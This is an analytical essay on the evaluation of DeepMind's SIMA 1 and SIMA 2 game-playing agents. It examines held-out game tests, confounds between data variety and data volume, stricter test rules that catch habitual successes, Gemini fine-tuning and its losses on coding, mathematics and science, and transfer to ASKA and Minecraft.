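Guidance also cannot supply the steps of a longer task. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 the goal of building a tower, it almost never succeeded. When they had it collect dirt first and then gave it the tower goal, it succeeded half the time. The agent needed a better sequence of goals, which strengthening the original goal would not have provided.

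*SIMA 2* describes changes to training, including extra rewards on some tasks for following instructions and being easy to control, but does not describe using guidance. Robotics researchers continued to work on guidance, and in 2026 they used a similar method on robots that tended to ignore instructions.

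## Training SIMA 1 on every game but one

SIMA 1 trained on an unusually wide range of environments. To find out what that range contributed, Abi Raad and colleagues trained additional agents on narrower sets of environments and gave them the same tests. Some trained only in the environment where they took the test. Others trained in every environment except that one, so they first acted in it during the test.

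### The agents in the comparison

SIMA 1 trained in nine environments, and the team had enough tests to measure success in seven: No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Goat Simulator 3, Valheim, Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab. For each of the seven, the team trained a specialist agent on recordings from that environment alone and a zero-shot agent on recordings from all the others.

| Agent | Where it learned to act | Instructions | Vision models |
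|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | All nine training environments | Yes | Pretrained, then tuned on game recordings |
| Specialist | The test environment only | Yes | Same as SIMA 1 |
| Zero-shot agent | Every training environment except the test environment | Yes | Same as SIMA 1 |
| Agent without pretraining | All nine | Yes | One network trained from scratch |
| No-language agent | All nine | No | Same as SIMA 1 |

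SIMA 1 and a specialist have both trained in the test environment, so the gap between them shows what the other environments added. The gap between SIMA 1 and a zero-shot agent shows what the test environment's own recordings added. The specialists keep SIMA 1's vision models, so they also benefit from images of other worlds, but they have not practiced acting in those worlds.

The agent without pretraining is a less exact comparison because its vision network differs in design as well as in pretraining. The team gave it a ResNet, a standard image network, because training SPARC and Phenaki along with the rest of the agent had worked badly in early experiments. In the talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, SIMA team member Marino (2024) described the pretrained models as "always helpful, but to varying degrees", but the benefit was statistically significant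 in only four of the seven environments.

### A 67% improvement over the specialists

On average, SIMA 1 did 67% better than the specialists in relative terms. If a specialist completes 30 tasks out of 100, an agent that does 67% better completes about 50, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the specialist completes only 12, the gain is about 8 points.

The team divided each agent's score by the specialist's score in the same environment, then averaged the results with equal weight for every environment. One weak specialist can raise this average sharply. Suppose the specialists have success rates of 10% in one environment and 60% in another, while SIMA 1 reaches 30% and 66%. SIMA 1's relative gains are 200% and 10%, which average 105%, although its average success rate is only 48%, compared with 35% for the specialists.

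The direction of the result is secure. SIMA 1 beat the specialist in all seven environments, with p-values between 0.0002 and 0.036, and all seven results remain significant after Holm's correction for running several tests at once. But the tests compare scores task by task, so they mainly address whether the choice of tasks favoured SIMA 1. They can't measure how much a specialist's or zero-shot agent's score would change if the team trained it again, because each agent had only one training run.

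### Success without training in the test environment

Google DeepMind's announcement uses a scale on which the specialists average 100. On that scale, SIMA 1 scored about 165 and the zero-shot agents scored about 90. Training on recordings of the test environment alone therefore worked about as well as training on recordings of all the other environments together. The zero-shot agents scored only a little over half as high as SIMA 1, which trained on both.

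The zero-shot agents almost always beat the no-language agent, even though only the no-language agent had trained in the test environment. Receiving instructions therefore usually helped more than having trained on the game.

The two agents in this comparison differ both in whether they use language and in whether they trained on the test game. To isolate the effect of instructions in an unfamiliar game, the team would also need an agent trained on the other environments without language. Its score would show how well an agent can do in a new game with only general habits, such as walking forward and clicking on nearby objects. This agent would probably do worse than the existing no-language agent, which also learned habits specific to the test game. But some of those habits, such as gathering resources, lead away from the task and could lower the existing agent's score.

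In some environments a zero-shot agent matched or beat the specialist, but Abi Raad and colleagues found that similar scores usually came from different skills. Specialists were better at interactions specific to their game, while zero-shot agents were better at skills that many games share. For example, in a hypothetical test of 50 shared tasks and 50 game-specific ones, a specialist might complete 15 shared and 25 game-specific tasks, for a total of 40, while a zero-shot agent might complete 33 shared and 5 game-specific tasks, for a total of 38.

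The team gives three examples of what carried over, and they differ in what they reveal about instructions:

- Zero-shot agents could use the left mouse button to grab things, because most games assign it that function. This is a useful habit, but an agent can learn it without language.
- They could follow general navigation instructions such as "go down the hill". The agent has to connect "down" with the slope, though one that simply keeps walking will sometimes reach the bottom anyway.
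- They could grab an object by its colour, since red looks much the same in every game. When several objects are within reach, only the instruction identifies the right one, so this is the best evidence that the link between a word and what it refers to also carried over.

Game-specific skills mostly did not carry over. Marino's examples of such skills include crafting a club, fighting a greyling (a creature in Valheim) and building a HUB (the player's first base in Satisfactory). An agent that never trained on Valheim may never have encountered the word "greyling". Even if it knew the right word, it would not know which menu to open or which materials a recipe requires.

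*NitroGen* (2026), which presents a more recent game-playing model, reports a similar division. The researchers pretrained the model on all games but one and then trained it further on the missing game. It did better than a model trained from scratch on the same data with the same computing power, and the gain was larger for common patterns of play than for mechanics specific to the game. That experiment measures how well a model learns a new game from a little data, whereas SIMA 1's zero-shot agents had no training in the new game.

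### How new was the held-out environment?

The zero-shot agents had never learned to act in the test environment, but their vision encoders had often been tuned on recordings of it. The team tuned a single set of encoders on some of its environments and used them for nearly every agent in the comparison. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* acknowledges this overlap, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also lists it among the limits of the test. SPARC was tuned to predict players' actions, so it may have learned which parts of a familiar game players tended to act on, as well as how the game looked.

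The specialists used the same encoders, so the overlap does not obviously favour the zero-shot agents over them. But it makes the test easier than one on a game that DeepMind had never recorded, because the vision models would have had no such training for that game.

Goat Simulator 3 avoids the problem because the team did not tune the encoders on it. There too, the zero-shot agent did about as well as the specialist, so familiar images cannot explain all of the transfer. However, the team had relatively little data for Goat Simulator 3, which made that specialist easier to match. To give the specialist its best chance, the researchers tested it every 200,000 training steps and kept the version from step 400,000, whereas they tested the other agents after 1.2 million steps. Choosing an earlier version guards against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and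 does worse on new ones, but it does not make up for the specialist's lack of data.

In WorldLab, by contrast, the zero-shot agent did especially well, but Abi Raad and colleagues give three reasons for interpreting this result cautiously. The team used WorldLab for quick checks, so its tests contain more general skills, such as recognising objects by colour. WorldLab also runs on the same engine as DeepMind's other research environments and shares some of their inner workings. Finally, some of its training recordings came from older versions with different physics and tasks, which may have weakened the specialist.

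A single strong result can noticeably raise an average across seven environments. If the zero-shot agent had scored 150 in WorldLab (an invented figure), an overall average of 90 would mean an average of 80 in the other six.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, an agent trained on all but one game "performed nearly as well on that unseen game" as a specialist, on average. That fits the score of 90, but the announcement does not mention that the vision models had often processed the "unseen" game, that three of the seven test environments were research environments, or that the two kinds of agent were good at different things. It also refers to "nine 3D games", whereas the training set in the report consists of five commercial games and four research environments.

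Matching a specialist is also a modest achievement, since SIMA 1 beat the specialist everywhere and was still far behind expert players in No Man's Sky. The SIMA Team later wrote in *SIMA 2* that SIMA 1 "often displayed brittleness in generalizing to new situations or instructions". SIMA 1 also played Hydroneer and Wobbly Life without training in them, but the team reported no success rates for either. It measured success in other held-out games only with SIMA 2.

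### More games or more data?

The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data, because SIMA 1 trained on both more environments and more recordings than the specialists. If each of nine environments supplied 100 hours of play, SIMA 1 would learn from 900 hours and a specialist from 100. To measure the effect of variety alone, the team would have to compare agents trained on equal amounts of data, such as one trained on 900 hours of a single game and another on 100 hours of each of nine.

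Giving the agents the same number of training steps does not solve the problem. Over 1.2 million steps, a specialist repeats its smaller set of recordings many more times, so it is more likely to overfit. The team used an earlier version only for the Goat Simulator 3 specialist. If other specialists also overfitted, part of SIMA 1's lead over them came from training them for too long.

Robotics researchers have more carefully separated the effect of varied training data from the effect of more data. *π0.5* (2025) reports training versions of a vision-language-action model for household robots on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. The researchers adjusted the length of training so that every version received the same number of distinct examples. They tested the robots in rooms absent from the training data, asking them to pick up particular objects from a kitchen counter. With more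 training locations, the robots chose the named object more often and completed more tasks. They improved faster with familiar categories of object than with new ones.

On longer household tasks, the version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes. This comparison is stronger than the one between SIMA 1's zero-shot agents and specialists because it also controls for the number of examples. The result still depended on a great deal of other training data, since a version trained only on the recordings from the 104 locations did much worse.

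*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a similar benefit in robots. With the total number of demonstrations held roughly constant, robots trained in more environments or with more objects coped better with new ones. Variety may therefore account for some of SIMA 1's gain. How much is harder to infer from robots, because two kitchens have far more in common than the worlds of *Goat Simulator 3* and *Satisfactory*.

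### Many worlds, or many instructions per scene

Training on a variety of games should help with instruction following in particular. A habit that depends on the look of one game is less useful when the policy also has to predict play in eight other environments. The same words also appear in different settings across games. Marino groups "get in the purple car", "get in the boat", "drive the tractor" and "go to the spaceship" as versions of one skill. A policy that learns to connect a vehicle's name with the vehicle on the screen can use that connection in all of them.

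The weakness in this argument is that the screen usually shows which game is being played. Valheim's forests look nothing like Satisfactory's factories, so a policy could learn separate behavior for each game and still make little use of the instruction. Adding games increases the number of instructions in the whole training set. But as explained above, the most that an instruction can improve a cloned policy's predictions depends on how uncertain the instruction remains given the scene.

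The table shows the difference for invented training sets in which all scenes look different, each instruction occurs in only one scene, and all instructions are equally common.

| Training set | Different instructions | Uncertainty before seeing the scene | Uncertainty after seeing the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 scenes, 1 instruction each | 9 | 3.2 bits | 0 bits |
| 90 scenes, 1 instruction each | 90 | 6.5 bits | 0 bits |
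| 9 scenes, 2 instructions each | 18 | 4.2 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 scenes, 8 instructions each | 72 | 6.2 bits | 3 bits |

When each scene has only one instruction, the policy can infer the instruction from the scene, even if the number of scenes grows from 9 to 90 and the number of instructions grows tenfold. Giving each of the original 9 scenes eight instructions produces a smaller vocabulary than using 90 scenes, but it requires the policy to use the words to predict the action reliably.

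*LangForce* trained a robot policy on four sets of simulated tasks with the instructions hidden. In three of the sets, each scene went with a single task, and the policy succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, the same scene could call for putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and success fell to 9.8%. An ordinary policy that received instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time on that fourth set, so cloning can teach a policy to use language when several tasks share a scene. That policy may also have used its instructions in the other three sets, but its high scores there are no evidence that it did, since a policy could score well without them.

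Some kinds of variety can even make matters worse, as Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, a study of large robot datasets assembled from many smaller ones. In a simulator, three policies trained on such a collection were told to "put the spoon on the towel", but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers attribute this to cues such as the camera angle and background, which can reveal which smaller dataset a scene resembles and therefore which task usually goes with it.

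They measure the link between tasks and irrelevant cues on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles, the link is

4 ÷ (4 + C)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of camera angles within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, every one of the four terms is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The formula assumes that tasks and angles vary independently within each dataset.

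Xing and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. In a simulation, they increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. The images became more varied, but the policy's success with new combinations of task and angle dropped to zero because each angle now identified its task. With a real robot arm, they first filmed two objects, each from a different angle, and the policy succeeded in 20% of trials when they swapped the angles. After they added recordings of a third object from both angles, success rose to 75%, and the policy stopped choosing its task by the angle.

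Different games resemble different camera angles in this respect. A new game could strengthen the link between the scene and the instruction if its players nearly always do one thing in each place. Instructions that recur across games, such as "turn left", could weaken the link, like the third object. SIMA 1's recordings probably contain both patterns.

Instead of adding worlds, *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added more instructions for the scenes in existing robot recordings. For a recording of a robot driving straight down a walkway, a vision-language model might propose "turn right at the orange table". A simpler policy, trained on basic commands such as "turn right", then generated the corresponding movements. Training on the expanded dataset doubled the robots' success rate in navigation tests. Some of that gain may have come from having more training examples, or more detailed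 instructions, rather than from having several instructions per scene. But the result shows that researchers can improve instruction following a great deal without new recordings or new places.

### What the SIMA 1 experiment leaves undecided

SIMA 1's training differs from the specialists' in the number of worlds, the amount of data and probably the range of instructions. Open-world games allow many actions in most places, and Abi Raad and colleagues had setters give live instructions in selected scenarios, so some scenes very likely came with several instructions. They do not report how many, or whether the number differed between games. The experiment shows that these differences together helped, and that some general skills carry over to environments where an agent has never trained to act. It does not show which of the differences taught SIMA 1 to use its instructions.

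The result also doesn't show that SIMA 1 uses instructions more than the specialists do. Training on more games might have made it better at walking, aiming and using menus, which would raise its success rate even if the instruction had no more influence on its choice of goal.

Counterfactual instructions, which are feasible in a scene but differ from the one usually paired with it, could distinguish these explanations. For example, both agents could be told to climb a hill when they are near a tree, where the usual instruction is to chop it down. If training in more games made SIMA 1 depend more on its instructions, it should chop the tree less often than the specialist does. If the extra games only improved its movement, both agents should go for the tree equally often, and SIMA 1 should be better at chopping it down.

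Separating the causes would require new training runs. Researchers could train four agents on the same total hours of play, varying whether the data covers one game or many and whether each scene usually comes with one instruction or several. If the number of games matters, the agent trained on many games with one instruction per scene should follow counterfactual instructions well. If the number of instructions per scene matters more, the agent trained on one game with several instructions per scene should do better, at least within that game.

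## SIMA 2: a Gemini model trained to play, and stricter tests

SIMA 1 learned all its language from the text in its game recordings. For SIMA 2, DeepMind started with a Gemini model, whose earlier training covered far more words and facts than those recordings contain, and trained it to play. The team also rewrote the tests to make them harder to pass through habitual actions, without following the instructions.

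### Teaching Gemini to use a keyboard

SIMA 2 began as a pretrained copy of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models. The team chose it over Gemini Pro, which is generally more capable, because games keep running while a model computes its next move.

In the first stage of training, the team fine-tuned Flash-Lite to reproduce human players' actions from recent images and an instruction. This is still behavioural cloning, but the model now outputs its actions as text. Images, words and actions form one sequence, and the same network that learned language in pretraining interprets the instruction. SIMA 1 had to learn both what "ladder" means and how to climb one from game recordings, while SIMA 2 mainly had to learn how to climb it.

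Training a language model on key presses can make it forget what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, the team mixed the game recordings with some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, which contains no gameplay. *SIMA 2* calls this mixture "crucial" for preserving abilities such as dialogue and reasoning, but gives no results for an agent trained without it.

### Adding reasoning to recordings

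Recordings of human play don't show what players were thinking or might have told a companion. To teach SIMA 2 to reason, talk and act together, the team created what it calls bridge data. It selected a fairly small set of high-quality recordings from all the training environments, each showing a player successfully carrying out an instruction. Gemini Pro then added reasoning and dialogue that matched what the player saw and did. In some recordings, the player corrects a mistake or follows several instructions in turn. The team also included moments with no action so that the agent would learn to stay still after finishing a task.

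During play, SIMA 2 can write out its reasoning before it acts, so an instruction can affect its actions both directly and through that reasoning. For example, if the user describes a house indirectly, the agent can first work out that the user means the red house and then walk to it.

But Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning after the players had acted, so the reasoning has the same weakness as hindsight labels. If a player chops down a tree, Gemini Pro can add that the agent needs wood for an axe, even if the player had no axe in mind. An agent trained on such examples might learn to write plausible explanations for actions it would have taken anyway. SIMA 2's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence that the instruction caused its actions. A better test would change "red house" to "blue house" in the agent's reasoning and check whether it goes somewhere else. The team reports no such test.

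### Rewards for completing the task

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Each task had a starting game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result. The team also rewarded the agent for correct answers to questions about screenshots.

For many of the tasks, the team placed people at random points in the games and asked them to explore and suggest several tasks that a player could complete from there. The team found more tasks by running its checking programs on recordings of human play, and removed any that a person could not finish within the time limit.

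Suggesting several tasks for the same starting state gives the agent a strong reason to use its instructions, since one habitual response will not earn the reward on all of them. Reinforcement learning also gives more weight to decisive moments than cloning does. In the earlier T-shaped maze example, using the instruction lowers the average cloning loss by only 0.01 bits per step. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end, using it raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.

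Tasks taken from recordings may help less, because players did them from those same states, perhaps often because the scene suggested them. A reward for completion also doesn't rule out detours. An agent told to open the map could collect nearby wood first and still earn the reward if it finished in time.

The team gave extra rewards on some tasks to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control, but does not specify which behaviours earned these rewards or how much they helped.

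### Tests that catch habits

The new tests, called SIMA Evaluation Suite 2.0, use the same three kinds of scoring as before. The team greatly increased the number of tasks that programs score in commercial games, often by a factor of ten or more. It also added stricter rules to some of the tests:

| Rule | Uninstructed behaviour it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The on-screen text that indicates success must remain for several seconds | Triggering the text in passing, for example by flicking through menus | A habit that ends in the right state, such as opening the inventory and leaving it open |
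| The agent may take only a limited number of actions after completing the task | Completing the task on the way to something else, for example by picking up the requested wood while gathering everything nearby | A detour before the task is complete |
| The agent must carry out every instruction in a chain, receiving each one after completing the last | Repeating one habitual activity, or continuing with the old task after a new instruction | A chain that follows the usual order of play, such as gathering wood and then crafting an axe |

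Chains are especially effective at exposing habits. In the earlier No Man's Sky test, SIMA 1 completed 34% of tasks and the no-language agent 11%. Suppose both agents had the same chance of success on every step of a chain:

| Instructions in the chain | Agent that succeeds 34% of the time | Agent that succeeds 11% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 11% | 3 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.2% | 10 |
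| 3 | 4% | 0.1% | 30 |

But chains also magnify differences in skill. If one agent completes 80% of single instructions and another 50%, their success rates on chains of three are 51% and 12.5%. The weaker agent may understand the instructions equally well but be worse at aiming.

SIMA 1 scores lower on the new tests partly because they no longer count some accidental successes. The tests also cover more environments and include more complex instructions, as DeepMind notes in its announcement of *SIMA 2*. SIMA 1 trained mostly on simple tasks lasting about ten seconds. SIMA 2's training fits the new rules better because it learned from its bridge data to stay still after finishing a task.

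Some of the games may also have been new to SIMA 1. The 2024 agent did not train on Hydroneer, Wobbly Life or Space Engineers, three of SIMA 2's ten training environments. The team does not report whether it trained SIMA 1 further before comparing the two agents. If it didn't, part of SIMA 2's lead comes from practice in those games.

### Twice SIMA 1's success rate

SIMA 2 completed 65% of the tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025).

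The human players had gained experience with the games while helping to record the training data. The team tested them with the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. Players often ran out of time because they were not paying attention at the start, the connection was slow, or the controls were fiddly. The team therefore also measured their success without time limits and treats that result as a rough upper bound on performance.

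SiliconANGLE does not specify whether the 71% human score was with or without time limits, which affects how close SIMA 2 appears to be to human performance. Measured against 71%, SIMA 2 closed 34 points of SIMA 1's 40-point gap, or 85%. If the 71% was with time limits and the same people would have scored, say, 85% without them, SIMA 2 closed 34 points of a 54-point gap, or 63%.

Moufarek and Bolton describe SIMA 2's performance as "human-like play". A success rate similar to people's is weaker evidence of human-like play than that description implies, because people and agents can fail different tasks for different reasons.

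SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on tasks that people judged and on tasks that programs scored. The team also used automatic checks to reward SIMA 2 during reinforcement learning, but if the agent had mainly learned to trigger those checks, it should have improved less on the tasks that people judged. The improvement was especially large in commercial games, where agents have to handle menus and more varied scenery.

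SIMA 2 came close to human performance at interaction, such as using a machine or talking to a character, and at handling objects. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind, attack quickly and chase the deer if it runs. People also did much better at combat without time limits.

Much of the weakness in combat may have little to do with language, since an agent that chases a deer and misses has probably understood "hunt a deer". The cause of failures in gathering is less clear. When an agent told to mine limestone fails, the team's results don't show whether it couldn't find any or mined something else.

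### Gemini without the game training

The team tested Gemini models without game training on the automatically scored tasks in all ten training environments. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and Pro 7.0%, even though the team had worked hard on prompts to help the models produce actions in the right format.

This control is nearly the opposite of the no-language agent, which had learned players' habits but received no instructions. The untuned Gemini models received the instructions and could understand their language, but had never practised playing these games with a keyboard and mouse. Their low scores show that understanding the words was not enough. The scores don't separate cases where a model chose the wrong goal from cases where it chose the right one but pressed the wrong keys.

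The team concludes that skilled action does not emerge from current large-scale pretraining on language and images. This conclusion was about 2025 models, and general-purpose models have since become much better at games. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of open-source video games, reports that the leading models are beginning to show "substantial competence in individual games", although the benchmark pauses the game while the model generates its next action.

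The remaining weaknesses are mostly in movement and timing. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), the best model without game-specific training, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed an average of 49.3% of the tasks in a set of Game Boy games. Models were fairly good at menus but struggled to walk up to an object or character and interact with it. *AtariBench* (2026) compared general-purpose models with reinforcement learning agents trained for individual Atari games. The specialised agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where both were available.

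General models can also avoid the keyboard and mouse by writing code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that finished the game by writing 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft player. These newer results come from different games and controls, so they do not show how a current Gemini model would score on the SIMA tests, but it would probably score higher than 7%.

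### What Gemini lost in training

The team also checked whether learning to play had damaged Gemini's other abilities. It tested SIMA 2 on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), both before and after reinforcement learning. The changes are relative to the score of the same Gemini model without game training:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
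|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model scored 50% in mathematics, for example, a relative loss of 15.4% would leave SIMA 2 with about 42%. The team does not publish the original scores, so the losses in percentage points are unknown.

*SIMA 2* calls these losses "only a minor regression" and concludes that skill in games "need not come at the expense of general intelligence". "Minor" fits the loss in coding, but the agent lost about 15% of the original score in mathematics and nearly 20% in science. It still kept most of Gemini's ability, which is an achievement because other researchers have found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation.

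The team also writes that reinforcement learning caused "no significant additional regression". This is right on average, since the mean loss across the three tests fell slightly, from 15.3% to 14.4%. But the loss more than doubled in coding and grew in science, while it shrank in mathematics. Without margins of error, it is hard to know which changes are due to chance.

None of these tests measures whether the agent follows instructions in a game. A model could get worse at competition mathematics without losing everyday knowledge, such as the color of a ripe tomato.

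### Tomatoes, emojis and sketches

The team uses one example to show what Gemini's language ability adds. A user told SIMA 2 to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." The agent identified a red house down the street in its reasoning, then walked to it. SIMA 2 could use what Gemini had learned elsewhere, whereas SIMA 1 would have needed examples in its game recordings that linked "ripe tomato" to the colour.

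The agent also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all its game training was in English. This is probably because Gemini represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, so the agent can apply what it learned from English instructions to French ones. When the team gave the agent emojis of an axe and a tree, it inferred that it should chop down a tree. It did the same when a user drew a tree on the game image and asked it to find such an object and interact with it appropriately.

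The examples differ in how well they show that the instruction determined the action. If the street had other houses, only the instruction singled out the red one. The same is true of a longer instruction to go upstairs, turn left into "the room with the tentacle" and fetch a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall. But chopping trees is common in survival games, so an agent with strong habits might chop one down without understanding the emojis or the sketch. A sketch of something players usually ignore would be more informative.

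In another demonstration, in No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 identified the objects from the user's description, walked over to one and, using the on-screen text, replied that they were plants containing carbon.

These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that SIMA 2 can understand unusual instructions but not how reliably it does so. They also don't show how often it follows a clear instruction when the scene strongly suggests a different action.

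### Remembering an earlier order

SIMA 2 has a short memory because it can process only a limited amount of recent history if it is to respond quickly. The team also reports that it has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and with checking whether it has reached its goal. Precise control and understanding complex 3D scenes remain difficult.

The agent also tends to act on the immediate instruction rather than on what the user said earlier. This may be partly because most of its training recordings were short, contained a single instruction, and rarely required it to remember an earlier request. Only a relatively small amount of bridge data does require memory.

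For tasks that depend on earlier instructions, the team paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro. At regular intervals, Pro reviews the recent video and gives SIMA 2 a new instruction in ordinary language. Pro also writes itself a summary to read next time, so it can keep track of a task for much longer than SIMA 2 can alone.

In one demonstration, a user told the pair, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." The agent then went left when told "Go right", stayed on the ground when told "Jump", and chose the item with the highest-numbered key when told to equip the one with the lowest.

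In this arrangement, Pro can keep track of the rule and work out the opposite action. SIMA 2 may then only have to carry out an ordinary instruction such as "go left". The demonstration therefore shows what the two models can do together, but not that SIMA 2 can follow an earlier rule when a later instruction conflicts with it.

Pro and SIMA 2 also built a campfire from a diagram and played a guessing game in which they explored the world and asked the user questions. DeepMind can replace Pro with a better model without retraining SIMA 2. But SIMA 2 still has to carry out Pro's instructions, and Pro cannot compensate if SIMA 2 aims poorly.

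### Too many changes at once

The comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 shows how much the whole system improved, but not which change was responsible:

| | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained vision models, with language learned from game recordings | Pretrained Gemini Flash-Lite |
| Training environments | Nine, including five commercial games | Ten, including seven commercial games |
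| Training data | Recordings of human play | Recordings of human play, bridge data and ordinary pretraining data |
| Main training method | Behavioural cloning | Behavioural cloning, then reinforcement learning |
| Written reasoning | No | Yes |

The team did not train a no-language version of SIMA 2, and the earlier result for SIMA 1 is a poor substitute. The new tests make it harder to succeed without following instructions, but Gemini's knowledge could make the agent much better at guessing what to do. For example, if a test starts beside a workbench with wood and stone in the player's inventory, an agent that knows survival games might craft a tool without being told to. Instructions would account for 55 points of SIMA 2's 65% success rate if it scored 10% without them, but only 30 points if it scored 35%.

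The team also did not vary the number of games in training, as it had for SIMA 1. The total rose only from nine environments to ten, so variety alone is unlikely to explain the doubling of the success rate. The two additional commercial games, Gemini's pretraining, the new data and reinforcement learning may all have helped. The team compared versions with and without reinforcement learning only on the coding, mathematics and science tests, so the effect of reinforcement learning on play is unknown.

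## SIMA 2 in games and generated worlds it had not seen

SIMA 2's 65% success rate comes from games it had trained on. Those tests began from saved positions not in the training data, but the agent had already seen each game's menus, maps and items. To test the agent where all of these were new, the SIMA Team kept several environments out of both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The team measured success rates in two of them, ASKA and Minecraft, and showed demonstrations from The Gunk and from worlds generated by Genie 3.

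The team then let SIMA 2 practise, with no human players to copy, in ASKA and in Genie 3 worlds. Gemini models set tasks and scored the attempts, and the agent's scores rose sharply. But the same model that trained the agent also measured most of this progress, so the real improvement is uncertain.

### Success rates in ASKA and Minecraft

In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village and gives its villagers jobs such as farming or harvesting wood. The game has its own look and rules, but players gather resources, use tools, craft, build and fight, as they do in several of SIMA 2's training games. Programs scored the attempts.

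For Minecraft, the team chose 50 tasks from MineDojo, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. The player has to fight a creature, gather a resource or advance through the game's tools and equipment. Each task has 15 starting configurations, and a program checks the true state of the game.

*SIMA 2* reports that the new agent beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed only two of the 50 kinds of task (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 completed 26.

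SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks, but this does not mean that it succeeded in 52% of its attempts. If the team made one attempt from each starting configuration, there were 15 attempts per task, or 750 in total, and one success was presumably enough for a task to count as completed. An agent with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would then complete about 27 of the tasks. SIMA 2's success rate was above 10%, because it led SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points, but it could have reached 52% only by never failing any of the 26 tasks it completed. SIMA 1's rate cannot have been higher than 4%.

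SIMA 1 may have achieved both of its successes in Minecraft without following instructions. Much of the ground is dirt, and spiders attack the player, so an agent that keeps clicking on whatever is in front of it may succeed at both tasks. The same may be true of some of SIMA 2's successes. The team mentions that it harvested coal, cobblestone and logs and fought spiders, zombies and skeletons. The Minecraft model on which STEVE-1 was based collected logs even when it had no goal. The team did not test an agent without instructions in either game, so these results are better evidence of transfer than of instruction following.

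### Looking for a campfire

In one ASKA task, the team told both agents to find a campfire. SIMA 1 had seen campfires in training, and the team uses "Go to the campfire" as an example of the instructions it could follow. But in ASKA, it struggled to apply the concept to a fire in a different visual style.

To find a campfire, an agent has to know what the word refers to, search for one, recognise it from a distance, walk to it and stop. SIMA 1's ability to recognise a campfire depended on how its few training games depicted one. SIMA 2 uses Gemini, which was trained on far more varied text and images, so campfires drawn in an unfamiliar style were easier for it to recognise.

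SIMA 2 described its actions as it went. It began by looking around, and when a fire appeared in the distance it wrote, "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." It walked over and reported that it had found one. An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acts, but SIMA 2 named the campfire correctly before reaching it, which shows that it recognised the fire.

The example is weaker evidence that the instruction determined where the agent went. Fires are easy to notice and useful in survival games, so an agent exploring out of habit might also end up beside one. The team could test this by starting SIMA 2 from the same place, telling it to find a workbench, and seeing whether it walked past the fire. SIMA 1 may also have failed partly because it searched badly, since an agent can't recognise a fire it never sees clearly.

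### Practice in other games or knowledge from Gemini?

SIMA 2 could succeed in a new game because of skills it had practised in other games or because of things Gemini already knew. ASKA and Minecraft make a useful pair for studying this, because they differ in both respects:

| | ASKA | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the training games | High, especially to Valheim, another Viking survival game | Similar activities, but more abstract graphics |
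| What Gemini could know about the game | Probably little, as players have had access only since June 2024 | A great deal |
| SIMA 1 | Only the most basic tasks | 2 of 50 kinds of task |
| SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 | More than 10 points | More than 10 points |

The team chose Minecraft partly to see how far SIMA 2 could rely on Gemini's knowledge of the game's look and vocabulary. They had not trained the agent to act in Minecraft, but players have posted many guides, videos and discussions about the game online. The team suspects that SIMA 1 did badly because it lacked this knowledge and because the blocky graphics were unfamiliar. Finishing Minecraft does not require skill at reading the screen, since four agents using the later Gemini 4 model did it without seeing the game or pressing a key, as Claudel (2026) reports in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*.

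Most of this advantage disappears in ASKA, which was released in early access in June 2024. Gemini's training data may include some early guides to the game, but far less material than exists for Minecraft. SIMA 2's lead in ASKA is therefore unlikely to come mainly from prior knowledge of the game.

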